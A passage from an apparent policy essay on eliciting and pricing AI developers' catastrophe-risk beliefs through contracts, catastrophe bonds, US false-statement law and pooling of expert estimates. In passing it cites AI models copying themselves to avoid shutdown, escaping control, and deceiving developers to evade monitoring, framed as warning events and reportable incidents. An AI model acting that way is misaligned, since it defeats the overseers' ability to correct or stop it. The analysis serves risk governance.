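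### Choosing the warning event

The official needs an event that outsiders can check, that the firm can't easily hide, and that the optimist accepts as a sign of danger. Few events do well on all three.

| Possible event | Can outsiders check it? | Could the firm hide it? | Would an optimist accept the link to catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent tester finds that a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down | Yes, if the official fixes the test in advance | Not easily, if the tester chooses which version to examine | Partly |
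| A model breaks into another company's systems without instructions | Yes, if the victim notices | Sometimes | Some would blame human error |
| A court awards large damages for harm caused by a model | Yes, but years later | No | It depends on the harm |
| A widely used AI service goes down for a day | Yes | No | No |

The second event has already happened several times this year. Yann LeCun, who blames such incidents on poor design and oversight, could expect more of them and still think extinction very unlikely. He might take Contract A on such an event and look like a pessimist. Before showing developers the menu, the official should ask them to agree on the link between the event and catastrophe, perhaps by stating how much the event would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

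The event also has to be quick to establish, because the contract lasts a year. An industry-wide event, such as total losses from AI passing a set amount, would be harder for one firm to hide and would avoid disputes over whose model was responsible. However, a developer's choice would then reveal what it believes about the risk from the whole industry instead of from its own model.

#### Hidden incidents

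Contract B gives a firm a $100 million incentive to conceal an incident. Suppose a firm believes there is a 20% chance of the event but expects to hide three out of four incidents. It then sees only a 5% chance of having to pay, so B's expected cost is $7 million and the firm chooses it, as an optimist would. At these prices, this firm's choice of contract no longer shows what it believes once it expects to hide more than 60% of incidents.

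A large fine for concealment would help deter firms from hiding incidents. If the fine is $500 million and a hidden incident has a one-in-four chance of coming to light, hiding it costs $125 million on average, which is more than admitting it. Basing the contract on an event that outside testers or victims observe is safer still. Charging firms for reported incidents also works against the White House task force's attempt in November to encourage reporting by limiting liability.

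#### Catastrophe without warning

Some people who fear AI think a dangerous system would behave well until nobody could stop it. Suppose one of them puts the chance of the warning event at 2% and the chance of a catastrophe with no warning at 10%. This person would take B, just as an optimist would.

The probability of catastrophe is the chance of the warning event multiplied by the chance that catastrophe follows it, plus the chance of catastrophe without warning. The menu elicits only the first of these numbers, so the official has to ask for the other two separately, with no bet to back up the answers. If a developer thinks every catastrophe would come after a warning event, its probability for the event is an upper limit on its probability of catastrophe. If such a developer puts the event at 2% and thinks one event in ten would lead to catastrophe, its estimate of catastrophe is 0.2%.

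### What a market price would add

Investors could also bet on the event through a catastrophe bond. They put up money that they lose if a defined disaster, called the trigger, occurs. A separate company holds the money as collateral, and the party seeking protection pays the investors a yearly sum called a coupon. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

Daniel Reti and the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in AI Frontiers in January 2026 that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. They assumed that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that for taking an uncertain risk, so the bonds would pay 10% to 14% interest a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover.

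Developers would owe a lower premium if they reported a low risk, whereas investors would lose money if they underestimated it. A developer's decision to buy cover at the market price would also be evidence of what it believes. At a 12% coupon, $100 million of cover costs $12 million a year. A developer that puts the annual chance of the trigger at 20% would expect $20 million back and should want as much cover as it can get, while one that puts it at 2% would expect $2 million back and should decline. This evidence would disappear if regulators made the bonds compulsory, which is an option in the proposal.

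The official can't read the probability directly from the price. A 12% coupon could reflect an expected loss of 2% plus five times that amount as compensation for risk, or an expected loss of 4% plus twice that amount. Both are plausible, because compensation on past catastrophe bonds has ranged from roughly two to five times the expected loss. A disaster that triggered the bond would probably also cause AI shares to fall, which could lead investors to demand more. But the investors who buy are likely to be those who worry least, so the price may understate the risk that most investors see. Even so, an uncertainty of two or three times is much smaller than the 200-fold gap between the camps' estimates of extinction.

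Investors also know less than developers. Under the proposal, independent assessors would rate each developer's safety on a common index, and poorly rated firms would pay a higher coupon. Carpenter and colleagues point out that bond markets usually rely on records of past losses, which hardly exist for AI. They propose that insurers estimate the losses from hypothetical AI disasters, which would help investors judge the size of a loss but not its probability.

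No AI catastrophe bonds exist yet. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes this to the lack of an accepted trigger, since an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not match insurers' losses. The official has an easier task than an insurer, because a trigger that reveals beliefs doesn't have to match losses, as long as it is more likely when catastrophe is more likely.

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for misbehaviour by present-day systems. Each developer would write its own trigger, and investors would demand a higher return if the trigger was vague or too lenient. This might produce better triggers, but the official could not easily compare the prices of two developers' bonds if they covered different events, so a shared trigger is better for eliciting beliefs.

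Reti and Weil think even a failed sale would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But a sale could also fail for more ordinary reasons. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) cites conditions in the wider insurance market to explain why nobody had issued a cyber catastrophe bond in the main institutional market that year by September.

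Existing bond prices may not be informative either. Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*, reports that the investment manager Man Group argued in July that existing cyber bonds were built to withstand the disruption from Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cybersecurity skills. If so, their prices would reflect little of the danger from such models.

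The bonds would be far too small to pay for a major disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private markets could manage losses in the low tens of billions of dollars with some strain, and that larger catastrophes are almost uninsurable. But a bond of a few hundred million dollars may be enough to produce a price for the risk.

### When a choice does not show a belief

A developer's choice also depends on its tolerance for risk. One that puts the probability at 5% expects to save $3 million by taking B, but may take A because it could not survive a $100 million bill. Another may put the probability at 10% and gamble on B anyway. Spinnewijn notes that risk tolerance and optimism can lead to the same choices but have different consequences for welfare.

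*Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows that choices from varied menus can separate people's beliefs about risk from their aversion to it, without using data on insurance claims or assuming that people judge their risks correctly. The official could offer a second menu with every price divided by 100. Few developers would worry about losing $1 million, so their choices should mostly reflect their beliefs. A developer that takes B on the small menu and A on the large one is probably cautious about money, not pessimistic about AI.

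A firm might also choose B because it could not pay the full $100 million. If it believed the chance of a warning event was 20% but could find only $30 million after one, its expected cost under B would be $2 million plus 20% of $30 million, or $8 million. To prevent this, the official would need to take the $100 million as collateral at the start of the year, as investors in catastrophe bonds put up their money in advance.

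A rich firm that puts the chance of a warning event at 20% might still take B to look confident. This would cost it an extra $12 million on average, but could save it $100 million on its catastrophe premium. To prevent this, the official would have to multiply all the prices by more than eight, which would make a warning event cost over $830 million. Most developers would resist tying up that much collateral, and the higher stakes would bring back the problem of risk appetite for the honest optimist.

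Looking confident may also please investors and customers, so a developer could bluff even if no premium depended on its choice. The official could reduce both temptations by keeping each developer's choice secret and leaving it out of that developer's own premium. A developer could still announce that it had taken B, so the contract would have to forbid this.

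## How the law separates honest opinion from false statement

A rich developer may bluff by taking the optimist's contract and accepting the expected loss in exchange for a lower premium. The official can also rely on the law, because US courts already decide whether people believed what they told investors or the government. An estimate of catastrophe risk is an opinion, so showing that it was wrong is not enough to prove that it was a false statement. But a court can find that a developer did not believe the estimate it reported, or that it hid how little basis it had for the estimate.

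Suppose three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each report a 0.01% chance that their next model will cause a catastrophe.

- Alder's internal papers give the same figure.
- Birch's safety team had already written a memo putting the chance at 5%.
- Cedar never made an estimate, and its chief executive chose 0.01% when the official's form arrived.

If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the fee equaled the expected loss, each would pay $100 million. At a 5% probability, Birch would owe $50 billion.

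### When an opinion counts as a false statement

Omnicare supplied drugs to people in nursing homes. Before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration statement, the disclosure document that US law requires, in which it said it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued the company for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued. They argued that Omnicare's opinion was wrong and that its directors had no reasonable grounds for it, but they did not accuse the company of lying.

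The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact, even if it turns out to be wrong. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's TVs have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor has already released a sharper one, her statement is false, even if she doesn't know about it. If she says only that she believes this, her statement is true as long as she does believe it.

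Anyone who states an opinion still states one fact, that they hold it. If the executive knows that her TVs rank second, she has misstated her own belief, and the company can be liable. It can also be liable if she gives a false reason for her opinion, for example if she says she believes her TVs are the sharpest because they use a patented technology that competitors lack, but competitors use it too.

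A sincere opinion can also mislead by leaving something out. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will probably assume that the company consulted a lawyer. If it did not, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, investors have grounds to complain, because they expect an opinion that "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession". They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

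A company does not have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. The law firm Hunton explains that if one lawyer out of many had doubts, the company does not necessarily have to disclose them. Readers must also consider hedges and disclaimers, according to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements*.

A lone dissenter can matter more when the opinion is a probability. Suppose nine of a developer's ten analysts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and one puts it at 5%. The median is 0.01%, but the average is 0.51%, about 50 times as high. If the catastrophe would cause a $1 trillion loss, leaving out the dissenter would save the developer about $5 billion. The official should therefore tell developers in advance how to combine their staff's estimates.

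*Omnicare* interprets section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers registration statements. It would apply directly to a developer's risk estimate only if the developer included the estimate in a registration statement.

### What the speaker believed

The False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for public money. It also covers false statements that reduce what someone owes the government, which could include a false estimate that lowered a premium.

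The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) concerned two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway. Public health programmes often limited what they paid for a drug to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The chains had discount programmes but reported their higher retail prices. An appeals court ruled that the chains could not have acted knowingly if a reasonable person could have read the phrase to allow this, even if they believed their claims were false.

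The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. It held that the Act is concerned with what defendants believed when they submitted a claim, not with what a reasonable person might have believed or what the defendants thought afterwards. Defendants act knowingly in any of these cases:

- They know that the claim is false.
- They are aware of a substantial risk that it is false and intentionally avoid finding out. The Act calls this deliberate ignorance.
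- They are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false and submit it anyway. The Act calls this reckless disregard.

The ruling matters for AI because honest experts disagree so much about the risk of catastrophe. Birch could point to respected researchers who put the risk at 0.01% or lower, and argue that its report was reasonable. That argument would not help if Birch itself believed the risk was 5%.

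### State laws on catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the closest to what the official needs. It bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith, but only if they are also reasonable in the circumstances.

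A frontier developer, under the law, is one that trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
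- carried out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is far below a $1 trillion disaster, so a developer could honestly report 0.01% to the official and still think an incident covered by California's law is much more likely.

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the amendments added an exception for good faith and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Birch would save almost $50 billion with its low report, so a $1 million penalty would not deter it.

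New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version barred developers from "knowingly" making false statements in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended law prohibits false or misleading statements by all frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the Act.

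In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not displace the state laws either, because it is self-regulation, as Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

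Under California's law, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting safety incidents instead of the state's, as the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. This option covers only incident reporting, so the ban on false statements would still apply.

### How the three developers fare

The table applies each rule as if it covered the developers' reports to the official.

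| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Omnicare*, sincerity | No breach | Breach if its leaders agreed with the memo | Breach if its chief executive had no real view |
| *Omnicare*, omissions | No breach | Probable breach if the memo was its main analysis | Probable breach unless it disclosed that it had done no analysis |
| False Claims Act, as read in *SuperValu* | No breach | Breach if its leaders believed the memo, or were conscious of a substantial risk that it was right | Breach only if it was conscious of a substantial risk that its figure was wrong |
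| California's SB 53 | No breach if its analysis was reasonable | Probable breach | Probable breach, because a guess is hard to defend as reasonable |

Alder, the honest optimist, stays within the law even if every independent expert puts the risk at 2% and a catastrophe happens later. California could still object if Alder's papers were so careless that its belief was unreasonable.

Birch looks like a strategic underreporter, but the memo does not prove it. Its leaders may have read the memo and honestly rejected it, perhaps because later tests were reassuring. If the memo was written after the report, it would be weak evidence of what they believed when they filed. If the chief executive never saw the memo, the report may have been sincere. Even then, the company had the memo, so Birch could still have breached the *Omnicare* rule on omissions.

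Birch might also argue that, whatever it believed, the risk really was 0.01%. In *Omnicare*, the Court said that section 11 would not punish an executive who thought she was lying about her TVs but turned out to be right. Nobody can measure the true probability of a catastrophe the way they can measure a TV's resolution. A new rule should therefore make it an offence for a developer to report an estimate it does not believe, even if the estimate might be right.

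Cedar is the hardest case because it has no earlier estimate to compare with its report. If its chief executive has always thought AI is harmless, 0.01% may be a sincere hunch. In that case Cedar is not deliberately ignorant, because it doesn't suspect that it is wrong. That would change if an email showed that the chief executive had cancelled a risk study for fear of the result.

WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds That False Claims Act Requires Subjective Inquiry* (2023) suggests that *SuperValu* may be better for defendants than early reports implied, because the Court described recklessness in terms of risks the defendant is aware of. The Court left open whether the Act also covers people who missed a risk so obvious that they should have known about it, and Cedar's liability could depend on the answer.

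Cedar is more likely to be liable under the rule on omissions. A figure as precise as 0.01% suggests that someone worked it out, just as an opinion about legality suggests that someone asked a lawyer. Cedar could avoid the problem by writing that the figure is its chief executive's impression and that nobody has done any analysis, so that the official knows to give it little weight.

SB 53 does not require Cedar to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. But they could do all of this by testing what their models can do.

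The official can make the case easier by asking for facts along with the opinion. The form could ask these questions:

- Who made the estimate, when, and by what method?
- Which other written estimates has the company made in the past two years, and what were they?
- Which figure did the board see when it approved the training run?

Birch would then have to disclose the memo or leave it off the list, and Cedar would have to admit it had no method or invent one. A lie in any of these answers would be a false statement of fact, which is much easier to prove than a false statement of belief.

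### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, is already collecting evidence about what AI companies knew. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer harms, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

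On 26 October the FTC also demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors that day. *Omnicare* will apply to any opinion about catastrophe risk in its registration statement.

A subpoena demands evidence but does not mean that the agency has found wrongdoing. The documents could show what the companies knew about the incidents and when, and investigators could ask executives what they believed when they made public statements. The inquiry may end without a case and may never cover anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

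The FTC can act against a misleading claim without proving that the company meant to deceive, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before advertising them. If Cedar told customers that tests had shown its model to be safe when there were no tests, it could face FTC action. But these rules protect consumers and would not obviously cover a confidential report to an official.

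### Employees as a source of evidence

The official may never learn of Birch's memo unless an employee discloses it. An anonymous staff survey can show that employees are more worried than their leaders, and a whistleblower can provide documents showing what the leaders had read.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to address them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law, so one of Birch's safety researchers could send the memo to a federal official and be protected. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

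The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an accountant who found the memo might not qualify under this law. According to the Assembly's analysis, the legislature removed contractors from coverage, although outside testers may know a great deal about a model. An employee of Cedar would have no memo to send and might struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that a hunch was false.

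The False Claims Act gives employees a stronger incentive because private parties can sue in the government's name and keep a share of any money recovered. That share could be very large if the fraud concerned a $50 billion premium. Oswald (2023) writes in *No Easy Out For FCA Defendants After Justices' Ruling* that, since *SuperValu*, internal debate about a billing practice can count as evidence against a company. Oswald, a lawyer at a firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the decision strengthens the position of employees who raise concerns.

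Incident reports could also help. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a developer reported such an incident and still estimated the risk at 0.01% a month later, the official could ask why the estimate had not changed.

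### Why honest memos may disappear

If prosecutors use Birch's memo against it while Cedar goes free, other developers will learn not to write memos. Suppose a developer expects a frank written estimate to help it prevent $5 million of accidents, but sees a 10% chance that the estimate will lead to a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10 million, so the developer will do better financially without the estimate. Its engineers may still discuss the risk aloud, or the company may send its estimates through lawyers and claim they are confidential legal advice.

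A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A chief executive who publicly estimates a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe takes a legal risk that a silent competitor avoids.

The law also gives developers a reason to keep written records. Alder's papers are its best evidence that its estimate was sincere and reasonable, and Cedar has nothing like them. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court accepted that honest opinions often rest on conflicting evidence, so a dissenting memo need not be damaging. But a company's lawyers may still be wary of such records if they remember cases lost because of memos better than cases won with them.

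The official could reduce the harm in several ways:

- Require every developer to make a written estimate, with a penalty for having none. In the example above, avoiding the memo would then save nothing.
- Promise not to penalise a developer for any internal estimate that it sends in with its report, however high. Birch would be punished only for hiding the memo.
- Keep the internal estimates confidential. California already exempts its risk summaries, incident reports and employee reports from public records requests.

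This kind of promise might lead developers to submit a very large number of documents. A developer could send in hundreds of estimates ranging from 0.001% to 20% and claim that its report agreed with some of them. The official would still need to know which estimate the developer's leaders used.

The White House has recognised the same problem with incident reports. In November 2026, its AI task force urged agencies to limit liability over cyber incidents. The task force's officials argued that the old thresholds for acting against companies may be out of date and could discourage the sharing of critical information, according to an unnamed official cited in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial site JRJ.

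Developers could not safely rely on this request because it would not stop California's Attorney General or a private whistleblower from suing, and would not cover a memo about the chance of catastrophe. To get honest internal estimates, the official would need a published rule that covers those estimates and binds anyone who could otherwise use them in court.

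## Setting a premium when honest estimates still differ

Suppose the law works and every estimate the official receives is sincere. Five respondents have seen the same evidence and put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 25%. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the fee could be anything from $100 million to $250 billion, and the official has to pick one figure.

Three common ways to combine the five estimates are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of the odds. The last is found by multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability.

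| Rule | Combined estimate | Fee | Fee if the highest report were 90% | Fee if the lowest report were one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.2% | $72 billion | $202 billion | $72 billion |
| Median | 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.8% | $8 billion | $16 billion | $1.3 billion |

### What justifies each rule

The mean suits a panel whose members hold competing views of how the world works. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is correct when only one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. If the official gives each of the five respondents a one-in-five chance of being right, the expected loss is a fifth of the sum of their expected losses, or $72 billion. The two most worried respondents account for 97% of that. On a panel of five, a single estimate of 25% keeps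 the mean at 5% or above, whatever the others report.

The geometric mean, which forecasters also call logarithmic pooling, works with ratios, so low reports pull it as much as high ones. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it typically does better than the simple average on real forecasts, perhaps because it gives more weight to experts who say that something is very unlikely. But a fee, unlike a forecast, is meant to cover the loss, and most of the expected loss comes from the chance that the pessimists are right. A single estimate of 0%, such as Jensen Huang's, would also reduce the fee to zero, so the official would need to set a minimum probability, as the Basel Committee did for defaults.

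A majority vote would settle on the median, because no majority wants a higher or lower figure. A respondent above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. But the median ignores how high the estimates above it are, and it depends heavily on the middle respondent. If that respondent moved from 1% to 10%, the fee would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion.

The choice of rule would matter less if the official only had to make a yes-or-no decision. If the decision depended on whether the risk exceeded 0.5%, for instance, all three rules would give the same answer. Tammet and colleagues found in simulations that different rules often led to the same decision while giving quite different probabilities. But a fee rises with the probability, so here the rules give fees that differ by a factor of nine.

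### When the answer lies outside the range

All three rules give a figure between the lowest and highest reports, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. If the two engineers in the first section had both got worrying results, each would have gone from 2% to 7.5%, and any average of their estimates would be 7.5%. But someone who started at 2% and saw both results, if they were independent, should go to about 25%. Multiplying the odds and correcting for the shared starting point gives this answer. Tammet and colleagues point out that this method needs a common prior, which this panel does not have.

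Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that any weighted average of differing forecasts is suboptimal, because it does not pool what the forecasters know. They recommend extremizing, which means moving the average further from the starting point. On this panel, the result depends on which starting point the official uses. If the official starts from 50% and moves the combined estimate 1.5 times as far from it in log-odds, the estimate falls from 0.8% to 0.07% and the fee to about $700 million. If the official starts from 0.1%, the same adjustment raises the estimate to 2.3% and the fee to $23 billion. The respondents disagree about the starting point, so extremizing reintroduces their disagreement.

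*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives a more extreme example. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which they know 5% of the balls are white. Each sees only their own ball, and an official sees neither. The official asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other person probably hasn't, and so answers 5%. If both answer 5%, every averaging rule gives 5%. But the official can work out from their answers that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. Mongin takes this as a reason to doubt averaging.

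Something similar could happen with AI if one tester found that a model can copy itself and another found that it can hide from monitoring. Each might put the risk at 1%, but anyone who knew both findings would put it much higher. Mongin adds that the difficulty goes away in the urn example if the two people hear each other's answers and reconsider. The official should therefore combine the estimates only after the respondents have exchanged evidence.

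### Weighting people by their record

The official could give more weight to people who have forecast well, an approach Cooke set out in 1991. Respondents would answer questions that resolve within a year or two, such as how many serious incidents there will be, and the official would weight their catastrophe estimates by their scores. Suppose the respondents at 0.1% and 1% score best and get 35% of the weight each, while the others get 10% each. The mean then falls from 7.2% to 3.9%. The fee is $39 billion, and $25 billion of that is still due to the 25% estimate.

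It is hard to justify such a weight from forecasting records. Superforecasters and experts made nearly the same near-term forecasts about AI this year, so scoring those forecasts would barely distinguish people who disagree widely about catastrophe risk. Records on rare events also build up slowly, because a year without one is only weak evidence for the lower forecast.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

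Drazen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can favour an informed minority. Respondents vote and also predict how others will vote, as in the truth serum, and the winner is the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say "yes" and expect others to agree, while those who know that it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. So "no" gets more votes than predicted and wins, even if most people say "yes". *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) also uses votes and predictions of votes.

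The rule would suit the official if a few developers knew something the rest of the panel didn't. But for it to work, everyone must agree on how the votes would split if the answer were yes and if it were no. Each person's prediction then falls between those two figures, and the true answer gets a larger share of the votes than the average prediction.

Suppose the official asks 100 people whether the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, and 40 say yes. Those 40 predict that 45% will say yes, and the other 60 predict 20%. The average prediction is 30%, below the actual 40%, so "yes" wins. Now suppose the 60 have read that AI researchers are worried and predict 50% instead. The average prediction rises to 48%, and "no" wins, although nobody's view of the risk has changed. The rule also picks an answer from a list, so the official would get a range rather than a single probability.

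### Whose estimate should set the fee

Charging each developer according to its own honest estimate would be simple, but it would penalize the developers most worried about catastrophe. A firm that puts the probability at 25% would pay $250 billion, while one that puts it at 0.01% would pay $100 million for an equally dangerous model. The more worried firm would leave the market, and the more confident one would stay.

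It would also remove the confident firm's reason to improve. Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million and cuts the risk by a tenth.

| The fee is based on | Estimate before | Estimate after | Fee saved | Does an optimist at 0.01% buy the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's estimate | 1.0% | 0.9% | $1 billion | Yes, and comes out $800 million ahead |
| The developer's own estimate | 0.01% | 0.009% | $10 million | No, since it would lose $190 million |

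The optimistic developer may think the panel's figure is a hundred times too high, but it still buys the measure, because the measure costs $200 million and lowers its fee by $1 billion. The panel-based fee therefore works even when developers disagree about the risk. Trout suggested leaving out a developer's own estimate to guard against lying, but it is a good idea even if everyone is honest.

Society benefits from buying the measure if the risk is at least 0.2%, and three of the five respondents think it is. The optimist would buy it under all three ways of combining the estimates, because the saving is $7.2 billion under the mean, $1 billion under the median and about $800 million under the geometric mean. If a measure with the same effect cost $3 billion, the optimist would buy it only under the mean.

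This depends on the panel noticing the improvement, which it could do only once a year under Trout's plan. A developer will also buy whatever impresses the panel. The developer might know of a $50 million fix that is better than the $200 million one, but have no way to show outsiders that it works. To reduce this problem, the official could publish a list of measures with the discount for each, and let developers submit new measures, with evidence, to the reviewers.

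The fee affects whether a developer makes a model safer and whether it trains the model at all, and the choice of rule matters a great deal for the second decision. A developer that expects a $30 billion profit would go ahead with a fee of $8 billion or $10 billion but not $72 billion. If the optimist is right, the $72 billion fee would cost the public a valuable model to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

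One way to ease this is to charge developers only for the difference between their model's risk and the industry average. If the average is 1%, a developer whose model the panel rates at 1.1% would pay $1 billion, and one rated at 0.9% would receive $1 billion. The reward for the safety measure would be almost the same. But developers as a group would pay nothing for their indemnity, and taxpayers would bear the whole risk.

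### The case against the panel

A company that sincerely believes the risk is low could accept all this and still object that the premium is a tax on an opinion. A pollution tax depends on how much a factory emits, which inspectors can measure. With this premium, the government would charge a company billions of dollars because some experts believe something the company thinks is false, and no measurement could show who is right. Even years without a catastrophe would do little to prove the company's case, and the experts would lose nothing by being wrong.

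The official also chooses the experts. People who study AI risk often took up the subject because it worried them, so a panel of independent experts may lean towards high estimates even if the official tries to be fair. An official who wanted a high or low fee could get it by adding two members with suitable views.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five respondents | $72 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
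| Plus two people who say 25% | $123 billion | $100 billion | $23 billion |
| Plus two people who say 0.01% | $52 billion | $1 billion | $2.3 billion |

The median resists a single extreme report better than the other rules do, but it is the easiest to control by choosing the panel. The choice of two panelists out of seven can change the fee by a factor of 100.

The complaint that the fee taxes opinions is the weaker half of the objection, because the panel-based fee is the same whatever the developer believes. A fee based on the developer's own estimate comes closer to taxing an opinion, since two firms with identical models would pay different amounts if their estimates differed. Governments also routinely act on disputed probabilities, for example when they decide how strong a dam must be, and the dam's owner does not choose the figure.

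The developer is right that the choice of panel members could decide the result in advance. To address this, the law could fix the combining rule before anyone knows who the members are. The official could draw members by lot from a list that includes forecasters with good general records as well as AI specialists. Developers and a representative of the public could then each strike one name, as lawyers do with jurors. On the panel of five, the developers would strike the member who estimated 25%, and the public's representative would strike the one who estimated 0.01%. The mean of the other three estimates is 3.7%, which gives a fee of $37 billion. The figure could still be wrong, but the developer could no longer say that its opponents had picked it.

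### Welfare when people disagree about the facts

Economists often judge a policy by the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. Mongin argued that the principle should not apply when people want the same thing for conflicting reasons, which he called spurious unanimity. He imagined a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the traditional way of life, and the rest want it because they expect it to leave that way of life intact. Everyone votes for the bridge, but at least one group must be wrong about its effects.

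Contract B costs a developer little unless a warning event occurs. A developer that puts the probability of the event at 2% and an official who puts it at 20% both prefer it to Contract A, because each expects to gain from the other's mistake. If they agreed on the probability, one side's expected gain would be the other's expected loss.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, would not count such a deal as an improvement. They require that everyone prefer the deal and that everyone would still prefer it under some single shared belief. A bet between two people on the price of oil fails this test. A cautious founder's sale of half her start-up's profits to an investor passes, even if she is much more confident than he is, because both would want the deal if they shared her estimate. By this standard, Contract B is worth offering for what it reveals, but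 both sides' willingness to sign it does little to prove that it is an improvement.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) calls an outcome inefficient if it is inefficient under every reasonable belief, meaning each person's own belief and every weighted average of those beliefs. In the paper's example, two economists bet $100 on whether a pillow has a natural or an artificial filling. They have to cut it open to find out, and the winner pays $50 for a new one. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects to come out $35 ahead, but together they are certain to lose $50.

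This criterion gives the optimistic developer its best support. The $200 million safety measure is worth its cost if the risk is 25% but not if it is 0.01%, so the criterion cannot rank it against doing nothing, and Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases. They also advise judging a harm to others by the belief of the person who causes it. On that basis, a developer that puts the risk at 0.01% would owe $100 million, however high everyone else's estimates were.

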